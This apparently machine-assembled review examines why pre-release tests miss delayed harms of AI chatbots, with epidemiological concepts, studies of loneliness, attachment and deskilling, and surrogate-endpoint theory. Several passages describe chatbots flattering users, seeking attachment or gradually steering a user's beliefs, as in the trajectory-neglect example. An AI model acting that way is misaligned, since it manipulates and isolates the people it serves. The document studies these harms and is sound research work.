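# Evaluating AI systems for harms that surface only years after deployment

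## What is a delayed harm, and why do tests before release miss it?

A delayed harm is damage that appears long after the exposure that caused it. Tobacco and asbestos, for example, injured people decades after first use, and by then millions more people had started using them. Chatbots built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of writing, reached the general public with ChatGPT in 2022. According to surveys cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults use AI daily. Some researchers worry that years of such use could leave people lonelier or less able to think a problem through alone, and that children who grow up with AI could develop differently. Developers decide whether to release a model after weeks or months of testing. If one of these effects is real and takes five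 years to appear, those tests will end before anyone can observe it.

### Basic terms

An *exposure* is what a person has undergone, including its amount and timing. For sunlight, that means how many hours someone spent in the sun, how strong the sun was and how old the person was. *Latency* is the time between an exposure and the appearance of its effect, which is a few hours for sunburn and decades for skin cancer. Cancer researchers sometimes split this time in two. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, a discussion of mobile phones and cancer, distinguishes an induction period, which lasts until cells turn malignant, from a latency period, which lasts from then until the disease becomes apparent or a doctor finds it. Researchers can rarely tell where one ends and the other begins, so they usually call the whole period latency. Suggested latencies are 10 to 25 years for colon cancer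 and 30 to 40 years for ovarian cancer.

The *late outcome* is the effect that matters in itself, such as a heart attack. Medical statisticians call it the true or clinical endpoint, which *Informed decision‐making* gives the standard definition of a characteristic that "reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives". A *surrogate* is an early measure used in its place. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the accepted example. Lowering it brings the patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure. Investigators like surrogates because they are often cheaper to measure and change sooner, but they do not always check that the surrogates are valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*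 cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which 17% used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed its validity.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who receives the exposure. An investigator might toss a coin for each of 200 volunteers to decide who takes a daily walk. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything except the walking, so a clear difference in how they sleep a month later is probably due to the walking. In a *cohort study*, the investigator assigns nothing and follows a group of people over time. An investigator might note which pupils in a school year play in a rock band, then test everyone's hearing at forty. Cohort studies suit outcomes that take years to appear and exposures that would be unethical to impose. However, they are vulnerable to *confounding*, in which a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome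 and produces a misleading association between them. Coffee drinkers, for example, may have more lung cancer than other people because more of them smoke. Confounding can easily mislead researchers who study chatbots. If lonely people seek out chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even when the chatbot has had no effect on them or has helped.

### Three kinds of delay

Harm can arrive late for different reasons, and the reason matters for what an evaluator could hope to catch early.

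Some harm builds up with repeated use, much as twenty years of loud factory shifts can ruin a worker's hearing even though a single shift does little to it. A skill that fades because a person always hands the task to an AI system would follow this pattern. At least in principle, small early changes should exist, and they should be larger in people who use the system more.

Other harm comes from exposure at a particular stage of childhood and shows at a later age. *The relationship between type, timing and duration of exposure*, a study of three British cohorts, defines two terms that epidemiologists use for such effects. A *critical period* is a limited window in which an exposure can do damage, with no excess risk outside it, and a *sensitive period* is a time when the exposure has a stronger effect than at other times. Damage from a critical period is permanent, but damage from a sensitive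 period may be partly reversible. *Life course socioeconomic position and cognitive aging in later life*, a review, gives the link between undernutrition in the womb and adult heart disease as the familiar example, but notes that empirical support for the critical-period model is not firmly established. A chatbot that becomes a five-year-old's regular conversation partner might affect how that child handles quarrels with friends at fifteen. A test before release cannot observe the child at that age, and a trial in adults would be of little use.

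A third possibility is that the harm occurs early but people recognise it late, as with a tumour that grows for years before a scan finds it. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that many emotional effects of AI systems are of this type. Someone whose expectations of friendship have slowly changed will judge the change by the new expectations and may see no loss. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot rely only on what users report at the time. Better instruments could shorten this kind of delay, but they could not detect an effect that has yet to happen.

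The categories overlap. The epidemiologists who proposed accumulation and critical periods as separate models later concluded, in *The last two decades of life course epidemiology*, that critical and sensitive periods are better understood as special cases of accumulation. Suppose *x*ₐ is the exposure at age *a*, and the weight *w*ₐ is the damage that each unit of exposure does at that age. The eventual harm is then the sum of *w*ₐ*x*ₐ over all ages. Equal weights give plain accumulation, heavier weights at some ages give a sensitive period, and weights of zero outside a window give a critical period. A record of total hours of use is therefore enough only if the weights are equal. Otherwise the investigator also needs to know when those hours occurred.

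### Four classes of long-term effect

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete list of what might go wrong for chatbot users over time. It defines longitudinal effects as those that grow or become visible only as the interaction continues, and sorts ten of them into four classes.

| Class | Effects | Why time matters |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person; emotional reliance that hinders human relationships | The bond strengthens as the system remembers past conversations; social habits shift only under sustained use |
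| Cognitive | Loss of skill from outsourcing reasoning and memory; trust beyond the system's competence | Skills waste through lack of practice, which no single session can show; trust drifts with habit |
| Epistemic | Entrenched delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion spread across sessions; drifting goals and values | Small shifts compound; a model may handle a topic safely in a short exchange and badly after a long history |
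| Clinical | Onset or worsening of anxiety, depression or suicidal thinking; compulsive use | Escalation is visible only across a series of interactions |

Most of the entries describe effects that build up over time. The scheme sorts effects by the area of a person's life they affect and has no separate category for children, so it largely leaves open whether people are more easily harmed at certain ages, known as sensitive periods.

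The evidence for the entries in the table is uneven. For the loss of skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on older studies of satellite navigation and how well people know the routes they travel. The controlled chatbot studies they describe lasted between three and twelve weeks. Such studies can detect changes within about three months, but it is for now an extrapolation to say that those changes continue for years, or that an effect absent at twelve weeks appears later. The table is therefore best read as a list of hypotheses.

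### Why tests of outputs and sessions miss these effects

In most safety tests before release, an evaluator gives the model a prompt and grades the reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which harmful behaviour can escape such a test. The behaviour may be *compositional*, meaning that each reply is acceptable alone but repetition makes the pattern harmful. An example would be an assistant that competently settles each of a user's small dilemmas at once and never suggests that the user try first. Or it may be *emergent*, appearing only after several turns, as when a model starts to express feelings for the user late in a conversation.

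Longer test conversations would expose emergent behaviour and some compositional behaviour, but they still would not show what later happens to the user, which is the more basic difficulty. An evaluator can tell from the text that a reply contains manipulative language, but has to study the user to learn whether it changed a decision. Ibrahim and colleagues add that standard tests assume one universal user, although people differ in what they bring to a conversation and models adapt to them.

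*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, illustrates how even a careful test can miss delayed harms. It uses real conversations between people and ChatGPT. In the longer ones, the earlier replies are ChatGPT's originals, and the model under test writes only the next one. The score therefore reflects how the model responds to a situation that ChatGPT helped to create. It doesn't measure which situations the tested model would have led the user into. The paper lists the omission of long-term interaction patterns as a limitation.

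Mitchell and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate the amount of worrying text from the time over which it appears. A user mentions signs of a mental health problem ten times. If all ten mentions fall in one conversation, they may reflect curiosity or an exploratory talk about the subject. If there is one in each of ten weekly sessions, they may point to a more serious pattern. A monitoring program that raises an alarm at three mentions in one session would flag the single conversation but none of the weekly ones. That is backwards if the weekly pattern is more dangerous. The example does not prove that it is, since ten dark remarks in one evening can come from someone in crisis. Either way, a rule that treats each session separately cannot distinguish a persistent problem from a passing remark.

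Chatbot training makes the problem worse. Developers commonly ask raters to compare replies and pick the one they prefer, then train the model to produce more like it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that these judgements are a strong signal of immediate quality but a weak one of delayed consequences such as regret or gradual over-reliance. A habit of flattering users could therefore survive both training and testing, since both reward replies that please immediately.

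A developer could try to simulate the years after release by having a language model play the user, which is cheap and exposes nobody to harm. But according to Mitchell and colleagues, most current simulators cover only a few sessions, drift into unrealistic scenarios over longer spans, and cannot reveal risks absent from their training data. A simulated user may also generate text expressing loneliness even though nobody has become lonely.

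### Products that change before their effects appear

Longer studies are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to run because companies replace models so quickly. OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). On 23 November it announced that it was aiming to retire GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 December, according to the copy of its notice in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The successor, GPT-6.2, was already rolling out (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). That schedule would give Sol 167 days in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Participants in a one-year trial that began on release day would lose access to the model there before the trial was half over, and an effect that takes five years to appear would need about eleven times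 as long as the model was available.

Tone is a large part of the exposure in a study of emotional attachment, and it can also change while a model's name stays the same. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI made the same model's tone more measured and grounded.

Published research already lags behind the products. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. Among the publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Their findings describe a model that fewer people now use, though Gabashvili notes that a newer model does not make the old findings false.

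Slow research methods only partly explain why trials test outdated models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) estimate that model families are replaced every six to nine months, while a randomised trial in medicine takes one to two years from design to publication. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. Yet 62% of the trials studied a family that its developer had already discontinued, and the extra lag disappeared among the 22 trials of families still in development. Although that group is small, the result suggests that researchers could close much of the gap by choosing newer models. This would help them study effects that appear within months, but the initial choice of model makes little difference for effects that take years, because participants will have moved on to other models long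 before the trial ends.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that when a chatbot remembers its users and adapts to them, two people assigned to the same product may be using systems that behave differently after a few hundred exchanges. Long studies of AI use will therefore mostly be studies of a series of changing products, and investigators will have to record how those products behaved as well as their names.

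### Trajectory neglect

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work underestimates gradual harms, a tendency they call *trajectory neglect*. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and supplies more of them, until the user finds other explanations harder to consider.

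Li and colleagues give three reasons why such a process escapes attention. First, it lacks salience, because a slow change in someone's confidence leaves nothing to copy into a report and inspect, as a dangerous answer does. Second, its cause is hard to establish. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to use the assistant, or both. Third, it is hard to measure. An investigator must choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of follow-up, and an average over all users can hide a group that is doing badly.

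Li and colleagues base their argument on how visible different risks are, but they do not measure how much effort goes to each. A review cited by Ifländer and colleagues lends the argument some support. It found that the vast majority of 144 open datasets for safety testing concerned content that is dangerous, toxic, biased or invasive of privacy, with little on emotional harm. The thesis is also fairly modest, since Li and colleagues object to inferring that sustained use is safe because a sample contains no bad replies, and do not rank gradual harms above catastrophic ones. The limits of output tests support this objection.

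They also caution that a change in a user is not in itself a harm. People ask for advice because they want to change what they believe or do, and an assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. An investigator who claims harm must name the adverse outcome, explain why it is adverse, and then examine its relationship to the use of AI. A finding that people write fewer of their own letters after two years with a chatbot would meet none of these conditions until someone showed that those people had lost something they needed or valued.

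## What do studies of AI users show so far?

Researchers have tracked loneliness in AI users for longer than any other possible harm, but the longest studies cover only about a year. Most trials last between two and five weeks. The effects they find are usually small, and some are improvements.

Researchers often report these effects in standard deviations (SD) so that they can compare results from questionnaires with different scoring. Someone of average loneliness whose score falls by 0.1 SD moves from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. One person would hardly notice a change that small, but it could matter across a large population.

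### Trials of using AI and of stopping

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. None of these assignments had a significant effect on how lonely or sociable people were. Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, but they chose how much to use it, so confounding could explain this. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it could not compare use with no use.

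A 21-day randomised trial of a companion chatbot, a product built to act as a friend or partner, also found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*).

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Working hours, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

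Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked an AI assistant. Only about 8% of the written answers mentioned this, but it suggests how an assistant that nobody treats as a friend could still make people lonelier, by removing small reasons to talk to someone.

Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, although neither difference had been significant on the last day of the ban. If those differences are real, a study that ended with the ban would not have detected them.

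This trial's results call for caution. Zhao and colleagues chose its size to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but the effect they found for loneliness was a third of that. If stopping made no difference, a gap as large as the one they found would arise by chance about 3% of the time. About a quarter of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with one in seven of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good, but that expectation should also have improved their answers about mood, which did not improve.

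The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent on AI each day. This would roughly fit an effect that builds up over months, but the evidence is weak because early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways.

### A year of chatbot use

To study longer periods, researchers have had to observe people who decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 people completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had recently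 used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on a life decision.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results on whether chatbot use predicts it. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

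The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots holds on both measures, while the finding that chatbots make people lonelier holds on only one. A stable measure may miss a real change over four months, and a single question is more easily skewed by a bad week. The two may also measure different things, since a person can have plenty of friends and still feel isolated. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, which seems right. Their repeated surveys show the order of events, which a one-off survey cannot, but something that happened between two surveys could still have raised both loneliness and chatbot use.

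In a second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. There was a small indirect association, of 0.02 to 0.03 SD, in which people who began as heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for much of their lower well-being.

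The second survey measured continued use, time with others and final well-being at the same time. The results could therefore mean that chatbot use led to isolation and then unhappiness, or that unhappy people withdrew from their friends and talked to chatbot characters instead. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants are also missing from the analysis.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed public Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They collected the posts of 1,984 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, for a year before and a year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. Software classified which posts contained signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thinking. The team compared the Replika users with three other groups: people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants,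 and people who posted about neither. They matched users on earlier posting habits and earlier signs of distress, then tested whether the Replika users' language had changed differently.

Signs of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher in the Replika group than in the matched groups, and signs of suicidal thinking were 28% to 52% higher. These percentages are large partly because such posts are rare. In the regression that compares changes over time, lonely posts increased by 0.44% to 0.58% more in the Replika group than in the matched groups. Those figures are probably percentage points, which would mean about one additional lonely post in every 200.

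The paper's results also appear to show that language expressing loneliness barely rose among Replika users and fell substantially in the comparison groups. Replika may have kept people from recovering, but the matching could also explain the difference. Someone who is not usually lonely but had a bad year would make a good match for a Replika user, and would then tend to return to normal with or without a chatbot.

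The timing of users' first posts is a further problem. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* notes that the 18 users the team interviewed often turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A bereavement in the same month as the first Replika post would make a person's writing sadder for a long time afterwards, and comparing people with their own past does not remove that effect. People may also have used Replika before they first posted about it, so the "before" year may include some use. The study is still valuable as a rare look at two years of behaviour, but it cannot support the causal conclusions it was designed to support.

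### Warm chatbots and flattering ones

Even short trials can show which features of a chatbot matter if they vary its behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

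In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew, however, and users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. A developer who tested only first impressions would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying the warm model and missed the attachment.

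Yet four weeks with a warm model had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, it was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to make all but very small effects unlikely over those four weeks. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the model's warmth. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people assigned to politics. A comparison with a separate group who had talked to the model only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

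Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. No one knows whether these people later have problems.

Attachment to a chatbot is easy to produce. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss emotional and social matters with a commercial chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. Over five weeks, their reported attachment rose by 33 percentage points relative to 60 people who carried on as usual. The figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users feel, because participants were told to confide in the chatbot and about a quarter of those who enrolled dropped out. The study does show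 that attachment can change a lot within weeks, whereas the trial by Kirk and colleagues found only tiny changes in health.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some used no chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. Users of the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, averaging 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as before. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, which accounted for part of their lower satisfaction.

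If that trial had measured only hours spent with friends, it would have shown no effect. The satisfaction result needs replication because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the measure as exploratory, but it could plausibly be an early stage of a slow harm. People who find their friends a little less rewarding might see less of them in a year or two. Or they might get used to the chatbot, as users of the warm models did, and their dissatisfaction might fade.

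*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which people talked with ChatGPT every day. The trial found changes in whether participants would take a personal problem to an AI or a human, including among those who had not initially chosen AI.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people who talked to a chatbot were significantly less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. The analysis excluded everyone who missed a day, which probably favours the chatbot, because people who dislike an activity tend to skip it.

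A longer trial avoided that problem. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised study of Flourish, a well-being app, at several institutions. The analysis included everyone who received the app, however little they used it. Loneliness fell in both groups over a semester, but faster among those with the app. Positive mood also improved. However, Flourish is designed to improve well-being, so these results don't show that a product designed to hold attention would have the same effects.

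Results also depend on what the control group does. In a study for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human partner. A third group kept a daily journal, according to Metko's newsletter on the study. Over two weeks, texting the stranger reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot did. A chatbot may well be better than no company but worse than a conversation it replaces.

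*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human contacts. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier. Both findings come from a single survey, so neither establishes a cause, but they suggest that researchers should not treat "use" as one exposure. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found similarly mixed results over three surveys of Chinese students. In one comparison, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely. But they were also more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety was associated with more loneliness later.

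### Skills without the AI

Someone can do better work with an AI system while becoming no better, or even worse, at doing it alone, so the useful experiments remove the AI and test people again. Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After only 10 to 15 minutes of help, people who lost access to the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

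The control group in that experiment had spent the same fifteen minutes practising, and may also have been spared the annoyance of losing a helper halfway through, so the result does not mean that fifteen minutes with AI destroys a skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also suggests that practice matters. Participants who were offered cheaper AI help asked for more of it, and the people who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their difficulty seemed to depend on how much thinking they had kept doing themselves.

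Trials with pupils and programmers suggest that AI help can weaken learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils practised mathematics with unrestricted AI help. They did better during practice than pupils who worked alone, but worse on a later test without AI. A version of the AI that gave step-by-step guidance largely prevented this loss. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well than those without it.

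All these people were learning something new. Losing a skill one already has is a different harm, and there is much less evidence for it. Much of it comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors began using AI that highlights adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

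*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' serious objections to the study. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. Doctors who had become less skilled would also be expected to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. The reported drop is large enough to justify a better study, but it does not establish that AI caused doctors to lose skill.

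Other studies lasting weeks or months also have gaps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new problems, tested right after they used AI, declined from week to week. The study had no group that never used AI, so boredom could explain the decline. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that developers neglect lost skills and addiction, cites a four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which users of AI assistants did worse on neural, linguistic and behavioural measures. Four months is long for this kind of study, but a short time to observe the loss of a skill that took years to build.

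Investigators also need to choose the right skill to test. Research on pilots, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* takes as the best precedent, found that automation left their manual control largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, a decline that a test of routine flying would have missed. People's ratings of their own abilities can't replace tests. In experiments that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews, ChatGPT raised people's scores in logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done.

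### Children

Researchers studying children have mostly measured schoolwork. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, at Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, keep a collection of research on AI in schools that held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. In their November review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), they judged that 52 of these, about 3%, could test cause and effect, up from 20 in their previous review. Five of the new studies of pupils took place in American schools, where there had been none before, but the reviewers advise against generalising from them to all American schools.

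The benefits seem to depend on design. The AI Hub for Education's earlier report found that tutoring programs that take pupils through the reasoning show more promise than general chatbots that give answers. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites an OECD finding that pupils' gains with AI often disappear when they lose access to it, and sometimes turn into losses.

These results concern learning, usually measured soon after the AI was used. They do not cover friendship, attention or emotional development, and there are fewest for the youngest children. In a Getting Down to Facts *Q&A*, Chris Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, said that very little research exists on AI in early childhood. Kirk and colleagues ran trials of loneliness and attachment, and Folk and Dunn ran year-long surveys, but the participants were adults.

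Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Such surveys don't track what happens to users later. Nobody could yet have followed a child from first using ChatGPT at age five into adolescence, because a child who was five when it was released in late 2022 is now about nine.

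### The early measures now in use

Evaluators who want an early warning can choose from many instruments. Kirk and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both measured loneliness with the UCLA scale, a standard questionnaire. The Lubben scale measures contact with friends and family. Mitchell and colleagues list newer scales made for chatbots, which cover compulsive use, unhealthy attachment and dependence. They also warn that software that infers a person's state of mind from text can give only a rough approximation unless researchers validate it properly. This caution applies to the Reddit study.

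The choice of scale can decide a study's result. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the loneliness scale showed an effect of giving up AI, but a general well-being scale alone would have shown none. Using many scales and reporting whichever ones change would be a mistake, because with enough scales one will change by chance. Investigators can guard against this by naming their main measure in advance, as Zhao and colleagues did with loneliness.

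Nobody knows which of these measures, if any, predicts lasting harm. Research cited by Yuan and colleagues links loneliness in general to later depression and dementia. But that kind of link is not enough to make a measure a surrogate for a late outcome. The changes a product causes in the measure must also predict the product's effect on that outcome. Researchers cannot check this for AI users yet because the late outcomes have not occurred.

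| Early measure | Longest follow-up in these studies | Shown to predict a late outcome of AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and social connection scales | 12 months (Folk and Dunn) | No; the one-item and broader measures disagreed about the effect of chatbot use |
| Distress in users' own writing | One year after a first Replika post (Yuan and colleagues) | No |
| Time with other people | 12 months, analysed at the second survey only (Zhang and colleagues) | No; linked only to well-being in the same survey |
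| Attachment and dependence scales | Five weeks (Chandra and colleagues) | No |
| Performance tests after AI use | Four months (Kosmyna and colleagues, cited in *Brainrot*) | No |

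## When can an early measure stand in for a late outcome?

In the 1980s, medical researchers wanted to compare treatments for cancer and heart disease without waiting years to count deaths, but the early measures they could use instead were unproven. Definitions of a surrogate at the time relied heavily on correlation, so an early measure qualified if it tracked the late outcome closely enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, thought this too weak and proposed a much stricter standard.

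### Prentice's definition and criterion

Investigators comparing two treatments usually test the null hypothesis that the treatments do not differ in their effects. Prentice called an early measure a surrogate only if a test of the null hypothesis for that measure is also a valid test of it for the late outcome. A treatment should then change the late outcome if, and only if, it changes the surrogate.

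This definition concerns whether a late effect exists. Prentice considered also requiring a surrogate to indicate the size of the effect, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply. An evaluator could therefore use a surrogate that meets his definition and still not know whether a product's late harm is trivial or serious.

To make the definition checkable, Prentice proposed a criterion: once the investigator knows the surrogate, the treatment should tell them nothing more about the late outcome. An invented example shows what this means. Suppose a developer adds a companion feature to a chatbot and gives it to a random half of users. Let *Z* be whether a user has the feature, *S* whether the user has cut back on seeing friends after three months, and *T* whether the user is persistently lonely after five years. Without the feature, 20% of users cut back. With it, 30% do.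 Of the people who cut back, 40% are persistently lonely five years later, compared with 10% of everyone else, and these two rates are the same with or without the feature. The share of all users who end up lonely is then:

- without the feature, 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 10% = 16%
- with the feature, 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%

The feature makes three more people in every hundred persistently lonely, and does so only by leading more of them to cut back. If you already knew that a particular user had cut back, learning that she had the feature would not change your estimate of her risk. For outcomes that either happen or don't, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, wrote the criterion as

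P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Prentice's own version allows for time. It replaces the probability with a hazard, λ, which is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time *t* among people who have not yet had it:

λ(*t* | *S*(*t*), *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*(*t*))

Here *S*(*t*) is the whole history of the surrogate up to time *t*, such as a series of monthly questionnaires. The equation has to hold throughout the follow-up, so it would fail if the feature began after two years to cause harm that *S* did not capture.

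Freedman and colleagues give a short proof that, if the criterion holds, a treatment with no effect on *S* has no effect on *T*. The overall rate of *T* in each group is an average of the rates at each value of *S*, weighted by the share of people with that value. Under the criterion, the rates at each value are the same in both groups. If the treatment also leaves *S* unchanged, the weights are the same, so the overall rates of *T* are equal.

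*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) points out that, contrary to popular belief, the criterion alone does not let an investigator infer an effect on the late outcome from an effect on the surrogate, *S*. The criterion still supports the inference a safety evaluator needs to clear a product, which is that if the feature leads nobody to cut back, it causes no lasting loneliness. But the feature must really have no effect on *S*, and a small trial that finds no significant difference does not establish that.

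### Ruling out irrelevant and cancelling effects

Prentice added two conditions so that a change in the surrogate would also imply a change in the outcome. One is that the surrogate must predict the outcome. If people who cut back on seeing friends were no lonelier five years later than others, a feature that made more people cut back would not matter for *T*.

He also had to exclude effects that cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, show that this cannot happen when a surrogate that predicts the outcome has only two values, but it can when there are three. In their artificial data, the late outcome occurs in 20% of people with the lowest surrogate score, 50% of those in the middle and 80% of those with the highest, whichever treatment they receive. The treatment moves people out of the middle in both directions:

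| Surrogate score | Risk of late outcome | Share of untreated group | Share of treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Middle | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone | | 56% have the outcome | 56% have the outcome |

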